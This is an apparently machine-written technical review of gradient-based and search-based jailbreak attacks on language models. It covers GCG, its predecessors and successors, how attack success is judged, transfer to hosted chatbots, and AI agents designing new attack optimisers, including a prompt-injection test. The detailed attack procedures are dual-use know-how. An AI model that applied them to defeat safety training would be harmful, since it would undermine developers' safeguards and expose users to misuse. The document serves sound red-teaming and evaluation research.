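# Gradient-based attacks on language models and the gap between prompts and internal representations

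## How text enters a language model and what safety training changes

Gradient-based attacks on language models find an input, or a change to a model's internal state, that makes the model do something its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker picks a number that measures how far the model is from the wanted behaviour, differentiates it through the model's computations, and uses the derivatives to choose the next change. Computer vision researchers had used this approach since about 2013 to make small changes to images that caused a classifier to mislabel them. Zou, Wang and colleagues got it to work reliably on chatbots in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), where they found strings of text that led safety-trained models to comply with a request when placed after it.

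Unlike an image classifier, a language model receives text, which comes in discrete units, but computes with continuous numbers. An attacker who has a copy of the model can alter those numbers directly. This gives the attacker far more freedom than changing the text, but the result is harder to interpret because there may be no text that would produce the same numbers.

### From a request to a reply

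A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" Software first cuts this question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. English tokens are mostly whole words, but other languages are split into smaller pieces. The 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers, for example, takes 27 tokens. Each token has a number in the vocabulary, so the question becomes a short sequence of integers.

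Each integer then selects one row of a large table, the embedding matrix. This row is the token's embedding, a vector of typically thousands of real numbers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) also write this lookup as a multiplication, which is the form attackers need. In this form, a "one-hot" vector *x* represents the token. It is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's index and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying *x* by the embedding matrix *E* returns the token's row.

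The vectors, together with information about word order, pass through a stack of layers. Many models have between 12 and 96 layers; Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B has 126. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes a weighted sum of information from each position and the ones before it. A small network then transforms each position separately. The model adds these results to the vector already at that position instead of overwriting it. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. By the upper layers, the activation at the final question mark can contain information from the entire question.

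After the last layer, the model compares the last position's activation with every token in the vocabulary and gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. A good model gives "Charles" a high probability here. The software appends "Charles" to the text and runs the model again, and "Darwin" follows. The model produces a refusal in the same way, when the opening words of a refusal get high probability.

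### Why an attacker cannot simply follow the gradient

Everything after the lookup is arithmetic that can be differentiated. A gradient is a list of derivatives, each giving the rate at which a calculation's output changes as one of its inputs changes. During training, developers compute the gradient of a loss with respect to the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, and adjust the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input.

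The usual loss in this literature is the token-forcing loss, L(*x*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the prompt and *y* is the opening of a reply that complies with the request. The probability of *y* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, if a model gives the reply "Charles Darwin" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If the probability is 0.01, the loss is 4.6.

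Suppose the attacker differentiates this loss with respect to one embedding of 4,096 numbers. This gives 4,096 derivatives, and a small step against them lowers the loss. An attack on an image would be nearly finished at this point, because a slightly brighter pixel is still valid input. But the shifted embedding almost certainly matches no row of the embedding matrix, so nobody can type it. Moving it to the nearest real token tends either to undo the step or to change the embedding so much that the derivatives no longer predict the effect on the loss.

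Differentiating with respect to the one-hot vector is more useful. This gives one derivative *g* for every token in the vocabulary, and *g*(new) − *g*(old) estimates how much the loss would change if the attacker swapped the old token for the new one. But a derivative describes tiny changes, and a swap moves one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. Deep networks are so nonlinear that the estimate can easily have the wrong sign. An attacker can use the estimates to shortlist swaps, but must then run the model on those candidates to measure the actual loss.

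Without the shortlist, the search is impractically large. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 640,000 possible single-token swaps at every step, and there are about 10^90 possible strings. Zou and colleagues attributed the failure of earlier automatic attacks on text to the fact that tokens are discrete. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), relies on the shortlist.

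### What safety training changes

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict web text. After this stage, it continues whatever text it receives. Developers then use instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good responses, some of which are refusals. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a request for ways to get someone's social security number, paired with a reply that declines and explains why. Training on this pair raises the probability of the words in that refusal, given the request.

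Preference training adds a signal about what to avoid. Each training example has a prompt and two replies, and training makes the chosen reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. In one example from the textbook, a parent who wants to go to the cinema asks the model to impersonate them in a chat with their daughter, who is home alone. The chosen reply declines and suggests a babysitter, while the rejected one cheerfully asks for the daughter's name. In the best-known version of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs and the model learns from the ratings. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that these ratings can be inconsistent or systematically wrong. It also describes adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it to refuse under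 attack.

All of these procedures score the model's replies rather than its knowledge. An update that erased the knowledge behind a harmful answer could earn the same score on the training data as one that left the knowledge intact but made a refusal the likely opening. Whether safety training deletes a capability or changes when the model uses it is therefore the central question, and it is an empirical one. No prompt can draw out deleted knowledge unless the prompt itself supplies it, but if the knowledge is still there, an attacker only has to find a state in which the refusal does not start.

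Developers can target the knowledge itself by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data. Bengio and colleagues report that this shows promise, though nobody can be sure of catching everything in datasets this large. They discuss refusal training separately, as a way to resist misuse when models "possess potentially dangerous knowledge". *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines a jailbreak, an input that gets around safety training, in a way that assumes the knowledge remains after that training. Under this definition, an unaligned model would answer malicious questions as fully as benign ones, alignment constrains it to refuse, and a successful attack restores the full answer. That is a reasonable working assumption, but whether safety training leaves the knowledge in place is still disputed.

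*The Alignment Veto* (2025) examines how models answer cultural questions across 16 countries. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. On some questions, the models refused even though their logits still matched the human data, so the information was present one step before the output. In two model families, the gap in refusal rates between sensitive and benign questions also grew with each further stage of training. These results are good evidence that suppression happens, but they come from low-stakes questions and do not settle what happens to knowledge of, say, weapons, where safety training is much stronger.

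The effect of safety training may also depend on the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to refuse. Fine-tuning on written reasoning that justified the safety decision produced a distinct kind of internal refusal computation in all three models. "Safety training" therefore covers several mechanisms, and a result about one may not apply to another.

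### Where an attacker can intervene

Depending on their access, an attacker can change the text, the embeddings, the activations or the weights. White-box access lets them read the model's internals and compute gradients through them, while black-box access only lets them send text and read replies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives the Llama and DeepSeek families as typical of white-box access and Anthropic's models as examples of black-box access.

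| Level | What the attacker changes | Open-weight model on the attacker's machine | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The tokens of the prompt | Yes, with gradients as a guide | Yes, without gradients |
| Embeddings | The input vectors, after the lookup | Yes | No |
| Activations | The vectors inside the model as it runs | Yes | No |
| Weights | The model itself, by retraining or editing | Yes | Only through a fine-tuning service, if the company offers one |

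Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but not every user has white-box access to it. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) states in its threat model that someone using an open-weight model through a hosted endpoint still sees only text inputs and outputs. Companies, meanwhile, have full access to their own closed models and can run any of these attacks in testing.

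Surveys such as *LLM Security* (2025) treat embedding-space attacks, which alter the vectors after the lookup, as a separate threat from ordinary prompting. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) calls changes to activations or weights "tampering" and argues that evaluators should use them even when they care mainly about prompts, because any set of test prompts gives only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. Someone may still find a prompt that produces worse behaviour, and tampering can hint at what that behaviour would be.

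The first three levels are nested. Every text determines a set of embeddings, and every set of embeddings determines the activations that follow, but most embeddings and activations that an attacker could write into the model don't correspond to any text. One token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry log₂ 32,000, or just under 15 bits, so twenty tokens can carry about 299 bits. Each number in an embedding vector, stored at 16 bits, can carry slightly more than a whole token. Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers that an attacker can set freely can therefore carry 20 × 4,096 × 16 = 1,310,720 bits, roughly 4,400 times as much as twenty tokens. A text prompt would need about 87,600 tokens to carry the same number of bits.

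The gap is wider in bigger models. According to Jurafsky and Martin, Llama 3.1 405B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and vectors of 16,384 numbers. Twenty tokens can therefore hold roughly 340 bits of information, while twenty vectors can hold about 5.2 million. These figures measure only capacity, and many of the extra vectors will differ in ways that don't change the output.

### How researchers count successes

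The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which an attack worked. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the common formula, which allows up to *K* replies per request and counts the request as a success if a judge marks any of them as successful.

The judge is usually a program. The oldest kind searches for refusal phrases and counts any reply without one as a success. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but it can easily count nonsense as a success. Trained classifiers do better. The one from the HarmBench benchmark is a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B that takes a description of the harmful behaviour and a reply, then returns yes or no. With graded rubrics, a language model scores the reply. Under StrongREJECT, a widely used rubric, a refusal scores zero, and any other reply is rated from 1 to 5 for how specific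 it is (*s*) and how convincing it is (*c*), which gives a score of (*s* + *c* − 2)/8. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625, above the threshold of 0.5 that Nguyen and colleagues set.

They applied one judge of each kind to eight attacks on three small open models. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time according to phrase matching, 62.7% according to a trained classifier and 2.7% according to the rubric. On one model, 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed had only translated the request back into English. GCG against Llama 2 scored 34%, 4% and 18% in the same order, so the judges have no consistent order from lenient to strict. Huang and colleagues list seven well-known attack papers and find that each uses a different combination of criterion and method.

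Studies that check judges against human labels have reached different results. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six common judges on the same two human-labelled datasets. The best agreed with people on 92.3% of cases in one and 95.2% in the other. But on the second dataset, which leaves out plain refusals, more than a third of the successes reported by the JailbreakBench judge were false. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found worse agreement with its 6,642 human labels, with judges often falling to near chance on the outputs of attacked models. Its sample probably explains part of the difference, because it kept only replies that another judge had already marked as harmful and so contained few easy cases.

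The number of tries matters just as much. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examine a 2023 result in which a rival method beat GCG by 89% to 31%. The rival was scored on the best of 392 replies per request, and GCG on only one. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of repeated tries on Llama 2 7B without any attack. They sent 50 harmful requests unchanged, 100 times each, at an ordinary randomness setting. Half of the requests produced at least one harmful answer according to the rubric, and about 42% did according to an informal reading by hand. They hypothesise that refusal training may amount to "probabilistic suppression", which makes harmful answers rare without ruling them out. The hypothesis is about the model's behaviour and leaves open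 what its weights still contain.

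## Searching for adversarial text with gradients

GCG, the standard method for attacking a language model through its text, combines two techniques that researchers developed for other purposes. The first, from work on fooling text classifiers, uses a single gradient to estimate the effect of every possible swap in the text. The second, from work on finding out what language models know, uses those estimates to shortlist candidate swaps, then measures the real effect of each before choosing one.

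### From typos to suffixes

The estimate comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which attacked a network that reads news stories one character at a time and sorts them into four topics. The predicted effect of replacing one character with another is the difference between their one-hot derivatives, just as for tokens. One run of the network and one gradient computation give this prediction for every position and every character.

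In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P was enough to switch a classifier's label for a story about Soweto's hundredth birthday from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. Swapping whole words was harder. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required every swap in a film review to preserve its meaning, they found only 41 examples that worked, about 2% of the reviews the classifier had got right. Someone attacking a chatbot doesn't face this restriction, because they leave the request unchanged and can add gibberish to it.

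HotFlip uses its predictions without checking them. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) added a check in *AutoPrompt*, which they developed to find out what a model had learned in pretraining, not to study safety. Hand-written questions were a poor test of this because the answers depended so much on phrasing. AutoPrompt searches for a few "trigger" tokens that make the right answer as likely as possible when added to every input. At each step it picks one trigger position, uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, runs the model with each one and keeps the best.

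With these triggers, the model RoBERTa classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a hand-written prompt. On a test of factual recall, accuracy was 43.3%, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier prompts. The search learns from labelled examples, so some of the gain may come from information about the task that the triggers encode. Shin and colleagues say prompting gives a lower bound on the knowledge a model contains, since a better prompt might always retrieve more.

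### How GCG works

Zou and colleagues used this kind of search to overcome refusals. The attacker leaves the request unchanged, appends a string of tokens and adjusts the string to minimise the token-forcing loss, −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where the prompt *x* now includes the suffix. The chosen opening *y* agrees to help and restates the request. Zou and colleagues didn't use a complete harmful answer as the target, because many different answers would do and the model might be much more likely to produce some than others. They also didn't target only the first word, because a suffix could make an agreeable first word likely just by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke. They expected a model that had begun to comply with the actual request would usually continue.

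The search then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at every suffix position.
2. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the most negative derivatives.
3. Draw a random batch of single-token swaps from all the shortlists, and run the model on each resulting prompt to get its exact loss.
4. Make the swap with the lowest loss.

The published algorithm makes the best swap it tested even if that swap raises the loss, which sometimes lets the search escape a local minimum. GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in the third step. AutoPrompt picks one position and tests replacements only there, while GCG spreads the same number of tests over the whole suffix.

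To find a universal suffix, the attacker adds up the gradients and losses over several requests. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. The attacker can also sum over several models, as long as they share a vocabulary. Otherwise the derivatives refer to different tokens and can't be added.

### Why the exact tests matter

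Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the current token's embedding is (0, 0), and the gradient of the loss there is (1, −2). The attacker predicts how a swap will change the loss by multiplying each part of the gradient by the corresponding part of the move and adding the results. For candidate A at (0, 1), this gives (1 × 0) + (−2 × 1) = −2. For candidate B at (−1, 1), it gives (1 × −1) + (−2 × 1) = −3, so B looks better. If the true changes are −0.5 for A and +0.4 for B, an attacker who trusted the gradient would choose B and raise the loss, but could have found that A was better by running the model on both.

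A simple quadratic loss function can produce this. If a token at (*x*, *y*) changes the loss by *x* − 2*y* + 1.9*x*² + 1.5*y*², the gradient at the origin is (1, −2) and the true changes at A and B are exactly those above. The gradient captures only the first two terms. The squared terms are negligible for a tiny step, but not for a step as long as the distance between two tokens. An attacker who could put the vector anywhere would choose roughly (−0.26, 0.67) and lower the loss by 0.80, but one limited to A and B can lower it by at most 0.5.

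*TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies another weakness in the ranking. The predicted change grows with the length of the move, so a distant token can rank highly even if it lies far from the direction of steepest descent. In the toy example, a token at (3, 3) would have the same predicted change as B, −3, although it lies 72 degrees off that direction and would raise the loss by 27.6. *TAO-Attack* therefore gives priority to direction. That would remove the distant token but not B, which is slightly better aligned than A. A better ranking reduces the number of wasted tests, but the attacker still has to test candidates.

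On real models, the gradient is a rough guide to which token swaps will help. *ADAPT* (2026) examines searches for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a model, and records where the successful swaps stood in the gradient's ranking. Successful swaps from GCG's shortlist were spread almost evenly through the ranking, whereas an accurate ranking would have put most of them near the top. When the candidates came from a method that ignored the gradient, the top-ranked tokens produced more than their share of improvements, but improvements were again spread almost evenly across the middle of the ranking. The gradient seems to identify a promising group of tokens but provide almost no information about how to order them. These experiments didn't use the token-forcing loss, so the pattern may differ for jailbreaks.

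A better gradient still helps, presumably because it puts better tokens on the shortlist. Each part of a layer adds the result of a computation to its input, so the gradient can flow back either through the computation or through the unchanged input. In *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that the gradients from these two routes mostly pointed in conflicting directions in Llama 2 7B, and that the unchanged vector had far more influence on the loss. Reducing the gradient from the added computation raised the share of suffixes that produced the exact target from 54% to 72%. Adding a second adjustment raised the share to 87%, with almost no extra compute.

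*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) instead accepts a less accurate gradient to save time. It replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged. Prediction errors can put poor tokens on the shortlist, but the method still uses the exact loss to choose which swap to make.

### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two open chatbots with 7 billion parameters each, Vicuna and Llama 2. In the hardest of three tests, the attack had to make the model output a specified harmful string word for word. In the other two, the attack succeeded if the model made a reasonable attempt at the request.

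| Test | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string, 100 strings | Vicuna | 25% | 88% |
| | Llama 2 | 3% | 57% |
| One suffix per request, 100 requests | Vicuna | 95% | 99% |
| | Llama 2 | 45% | 56% |
| One universal suffix, 100 new requests | Vicuna | 98% | 98% |
| | Llama 2 | 35% | 84% |

Two earlier methods that relax tokens into continuous mixtures produced none of the exact strings. On Vicuna, AutoPrompt did about as well as GCG when any compliant reply counted as success, so searching all positions helped mainly on harder problems. Surprisingly, on Llama 2, a suffix optimized for 25 requests at once succeeded on 88% of them, while suffixes tailored to a single request succeeded only 56% of the time. Optimizing for many requests may keep the search from settling on a suffix that produces one particular opening and nothing after it.

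The percentages are less reliable than the comparison. When Li and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 2 as a baseline, it succeeded on 38% of requests with individual suffixes and 27% with universal ones. They judged success with the HarmBench classifier, whereas Zou and colleagues relied partly on human judgement, which probably explains some of the difference between the two papers' results.

### Transfer to other models

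Zou and colleagues also tried suffixes found with Vicuna and a related model, Guanaco, on commercial chatbots that they could reach only through text. Their introduction gives success rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude. The detailed results are more mixed, at 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4, 66.0% for Google's PaLM 2, 47.9% for Claude 1 and 2.1% for Claude 2. In these results, a request counted as a success if it worked with any of three suffixes or with all three combined. The best single suffix reached 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4, compared with 1.8% and 8.0% without a suffix. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, which may be why OpenAI's models were so vulnerable. All of these models are now several generations old.

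"Universal" can mean that a suffix works on many requests or that it works on many models, and later evidence supports the first much better than the second. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer among 13 open models and found it inconsistent. They also found that models whose safety training consisted only of fine-tuning on examples were easy to break, and that most suffixes that worked on these models also worked on new requests from five other domains. Models trained on preferences were extremely hard to break, even with suffixes optimised directly against them.

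The failures in that last finding were partly due to a weak optimiser, not just to the models. Meta trained Llama 2's chat version with human feedback, and Li and colleagues' refined gradient raised the success rate of universal suffixes against it from 27% to 60%.

Suffixes transfer unevenly even between requests to the same model. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, for each of four small models. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. Other suffixes failed on the request they were optimized for but succeeded on different ones. Similarity in meaning between requests explained at most 5% of the variation in transfer. A better predictor was how far a suffix pushed the model's activations away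 from the direction associated with refusal.

Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5, the easier model to attack, than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. Successful transfer may therefore depend more on the target's weakness than on anything the two models share.

Optimising a suffix for too long can also make it transfer less well. In Zou and colleagues' runs, transfer to commercial models improved during the first half of the search and then declined, while the loss on the source models was still falling slowly. The suffix had begun overfitting to the source models.

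### Searching without gradients

An attacker who can't compute gradients needs another way to find candidate prompts. Random search changes tokens at random and keeps changes that make the desired opening of the reply more likely. Genetic search combines and mutates a population of prompts and keeps the best. Another method uses a second language model to revise the request repeatedly, based on the target model's replies.

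In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) compared these approaches with their own random search method, RAILS. They took the figures for the other methods from earlier publications, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Source of new candidates | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradient shortlist | 43.9% | 90.2% |
| PRS | Random swaps, inside a long hand-written template | 82.0% | 82.9% |
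| AutoDAN | Genetic search, starting from human-written jailbreaks | 2.4% | 90.2% |
| PAIR | Rewriting by another model | 9.8% | 63.4% |
| TAP | Rewriting along several branches at once | 7.3% | 65.0% |
| RAILS | Random swaps, no template | 90.2% | 100.0% |

Rewriting and genetic search did reasonably well on Vicuna but far worse on Llama 2. They produce readable prompts, but at least in these implementations, they didn't control individual tokens closely enough to overcome stronger refusal training.

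RAILS searches like GCG but without the gradient-based shortlist. It makes random token swaps, measures the exact loss of each and keeps the best. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. On Llama 2, the full method succeeded about twice as often as GCG, but most of that advantage comes from how it chooses which suffixes to submit, not from searching without gradients. RAILS saves every suffix it tries. At the end, it takes 100 varied candidates, generates the model's replies to them, uses a classifier to find the harmful replies, and submits up to 20 of the suffixes that produced them. GCG submits only the suffix with the lowest loss.

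Nurlanov and colleagues separated these effects in a controlled test on Llama 2. With the same number of loss evaluations and one attempt each, the bare random search succeeded on 42% of requests (±4 points) and GCG on 45% (±5). Full RAILS reached 80%, and still reached 78% when only one final attempt counted, but that attempt had already passed a check of the model's replies. RAILS's new loss function accounted for only about 3 points. A fair comparison with full RAILS would give GCG the same selection stage.

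A search that doesn't use gradients can combine models with different vocabularies, because each model can split the same text into its own tokens. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen together worked on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 51.2% of requests to Gemini Pro 1.5. Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that mixing vocabularies is the main reason the suffixes transfer. The gain is substantial for Gemini, where the best single source model reached 31.7%. The evidence for GPT-4 Turbo is weak. The best result was 22.0%, from a different trio of models, against 14.6% for the best single source model. All of these rates are multiples of 1/41, which implies a test set of 41 requests, so the difference for GPT-4 Turbo is three requests.

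### What the gradient adds

The controlled test suggests that the gradient adds almost nothing for ordinary jailbreaks on Llama 2. It does help on a harder task, forcing models to output random sequences of tokens. *Claudini* (2026) compares 33 published attacks on this task, with the same amount of computation for each. Averaged over five models, GCG's final loss was 4.43. RAILS and an adapted version of PRS, which don't use the gradient, finished near the bottom of the ranking at 13.01 and 12.33. AutoPrompt, which uses the gradient but searches one position at a time, finished at 9.24.

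This is likely because many token swaps can move a chatbot toward an agreeable opening, so a random batch will usually contain one that helps. Useful swaps are rare when the target is a random string of tokens, so a shortlist that raises the odds of including one becomes valuable.

Even natural openings vary widely in difficulty. In *FLRT*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) compared the probabilities that Llama 3 8B gave to two agreeable first words after a harmful request, before any attack. One had a probability of about 4 in a million, which gives a starting token-forcing loss of 12.4. The other had a probability of about 8 in a quadrillion, which gives a starting loss of 32.5. The attacker's choice of opening can therefore change the result of a comparison between optimisers.

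In principle, the gradient only makes the search faster. Random search can make any swap that GCG can, so with unlimited time it would find the same suffixes. With a fixed budget, a large enough difference in speed determines whether the search succeeds. But using the gradient requires the model's weights and ties the search to one vocabulary.

### Readable attacks

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, so a filter can easily catch them by measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. Several groups have therefore tried to make the search produce ordinary prose.

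The obvious way to make adversarial text fluent is to add its perplexity to the loss. Thompson and Sklar found that the optimiser could lower perplexity without producing fluent text. It repeated the same token dozens of times, because repetition is easy to predict, or found nonsense that happened to have low perplexity under the attacked model. They fixed this by averaging the perplexity over several models and adding a penalty for repetition.

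They also changed the target. On heavily trained models such as Llama 2, the token-forcing loss could fall almost to zero and the model would still refuse right after the forced opening. So they fine-tuned a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests and searched for a prompt that made the original behave like the copy. With both changes, the attack worked on more than 93% of requests to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 7B, as judged by GPT-4o.

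Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025) also stopped targeting a single fixed opening in *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*. Their attack accepts any reply with the right meaning, regardless of wording. It uses a tree search to build a prompt one token at a time, discarding branches that stop reading naturally. They report an average success rate of 89.4% across 18 models, with 100% on 11 of them.

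Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, kept GCG's loop but replaced the gradient with a diffusion language model. Such a model can fill in a blank anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides, instead of writing from left to right. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a prompt that consists entirely of blanks.
2. Pick some positions and ask the diffusion model which tokens would fit there.
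3. Build a batch of candidates from these suggestions, and have the diffusion model fill in any remaining blanks so that the target can read the text.
4. Measure the exact loss of each candidate on the target model, with a penalty for unnatural text, and keep the best.

The attack needs probabilities from the target model but no gradients. On 48 harmful requests, it succeeded 85.4% of the time against Llama 3 8B and 70.8% against Llama 3 70B. The next best attack, also based on diffusion, reached 22.9% and 29.2%. GCG reached 0% and 4.2%.

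GCG's score of zero overstates the difference. To save memory, Turbal and colleagues stored each weight of every target model in 4 bits. With 16-bit weights, GCG reached 25% on the 8B model. They suspect that rounding the weights makes the gradient less accurate. Their method also has a selection stage like the one in RAILS, which generates full replies, has a judge score them, and picks the final prompt from a pool of at least eight. The results also depend heavily on the target. AutoDAN succeeded on 91.7% of requests to Qwen 2.5 7B and on none to either Llama model.

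Together with RAILS, these results show that GCG's gradient-based step for proposing candidates can be replaced. Candidates can also be chosen at random or generated by another language model. GCG, RAILS and Greedy Coordinate Diffusion all measure the candidates' exact loss on the target.

### Agents that design optimisers

*Claudini* uses an AI agent to invent new search methods. The agent gets the code and results of 33 known attacks and a program that scores new ones under a fixed computing budget. It proposes a method, implements it, reads the result and tries again, without human help. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 made about 100 attempts at the random-target task on three small open models.

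For comparison, Optuna, a standard program for tuning settings, ran 100 trials on each of the 25 strongest known methods. On new targets and five models, the agent's best methods had an average loss of 1.85, against 2.51 for the best tuned method. But on Llama 2 7B, tuned GCG reached 3.05 while the agent's two best methods were above 4, and on Gemma 2 2B an older method beat everything the agent produced. Tuning alone lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, almost level with the best of its successors at their published settings, so some of the progress since 2023 may come from better settings.

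The team then tested the methods on a different problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model is processing, such as a web page. The target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 that its developers trained to ignore such instructions. The attack had to make it output one fixed word instead of following the user's request. The best method from Claude succeeded on all 50 test cases, as did one designed by another model, Kimi K2.6. The best tuned baseline succeeded on 82%. None of the agents had worked on this model or task. Making a model output one fixed word is much easier than getting a detailed harmful answer, though, so the result is stronger evidence of how well the optimiser works than of what an attacker could extract.

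Most of the progress came from combining existing methods, and the rest came largely from tuning. Claude's best method merges two variants of an existing continuous relaxation with the gradient adjustment that Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. When the team gave Claude only GCG and internet access, its best loss on the training targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. For GPT-5.5, the corresponding losses were 6.03 and 1.06. *Claudini* describes the few new ideas as mostly ways to restart stalled progress, such as changing some tokens at random.

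### What local search misses

The random-target task had a simple solution: because each target was ten tokens long and the prompt could be fifteen, the prompt could contain the target and ask the model to repeat it. Only one of the four agents, the one running GPT-5.5, found this. Within eight attempts, it was starting its search from a prompt that already included the target. Its loss on new targets fell to 0.04, the lowest of any agent. The team told it to drop the idea because they wanted better optimisers. The trick also didn't help on the prompt-injection task, where that version did worse than the tuned baselines.

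A person would probably think within minutes of asking the model to repeat the target. The published methods clearly didn't find this approach, since their average losses ended above 3. GCG changes one token at a time, choosing the candidate that gives the lowest loss immediately. An instruction to repeat something barely lowers the loss until the prompt contains something to repeat, and scattered pieces of the target may barely lower it without the instruction. Choosing each swap by its immediate effect therefore doesn't favor starting on either.

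Search can sometimes find prompts that copy the target. Thompson and Sklar found that token-forcing searches often rediscovered prompts that state part of it. Their targets were ordinary English sentences, where each copied word may by itself make the next one more likely. That would help local search, which can find a solution when each part improves the score but tends to miss one that improves it only when complete.

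Many improvements to GCG are meant to get around this. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) starts with many short runs and pools their suffixes, so that the attack doesn't depend on where one long run gets stuck. Continuous relaxations let every position change at once. The agents in *Claudini* had a similar problem when searching for new attack methods, because they mostly made small changes to existing ones. Some of them may have seen the shortcut and regarded it as cheating, so the result doesn't show that they couldn't think of it.

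A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no prompt would work. In the random-target task, a successful prompt almost certainly existed every time, and dozens of methods failed to find it. Refusals can also be sensitive to changes that no single swap would make. After the GCG attacks on GPT-3.5, one member of Zou and colleagues' team reworded the requests that the model still refused, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and the model then complied with nearly all of them.

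## Relaxing tokens into mixtures and rounding back

GCG changes one token at a time and uses the gradient only to decide which swaps to test. A continuous relaxation temporarily lets each position hold a mixture of tokens. The attacker gives every token in the vocabulary a weight at each position and feeds the model the weighted average of their embeddings. Because the weights can change by any small amount, ordinary gradient descent can adjust the whole suffix at once. At the end the attacker has to convert the mixtures back to whole tokens, which can undo much of the progress.

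*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) writes the average as e(π) = Σ π_*j* e(*j*), where π_*j* is the weight of token *j* and e(*j*) is its embedding. The weights at each position are nonnegative and add up to 1. One-hot weights give a single token's embedding, so the search space still contains every real suffix. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has 640,000 weights. Each step adjusts all of them with one run of the model and one gradient computation, usually followed by another run to test the rounded suffix, while GCG runs the model on hundreds of candidates per step.

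The same relaxation has uses beyond attacks. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) uses it to infer a model's prompt from its outputs.

### The rounding gap

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 1), and the loss is the squared distance to (0.5, 0.5). An equal mixture of B and C lies on the target, so its loss is 0, while each real token has a loss of 0.5. Rounding the mixture to any of the three tokens therefore raises the loss by 0.5, and this increase is the rounding gap.

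A more uneven mixture has a smaller gap. With a weight of 0.9 on C and 0.1 on B, the loss is 0.32, and rounding to C raises it by only 0.18. The attacker still ends up with a loss of 0.5, so shrinking the gap helps only if it also leads the search to a better token. Suppose a token D at (0.6, 0.6) has a loss of 0.02. The gradient is zero at the equal mixture of B and C, so descent stops there and never finds D. Forbidding equal mixtures removes this stopping point and gives the search a chance to reach D.

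The same problem occurs in real models. In *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that the optimised weights at a position were usually spread over many tokens, and that replacing each mixture with its highest-weighted token sharply increased the loss.

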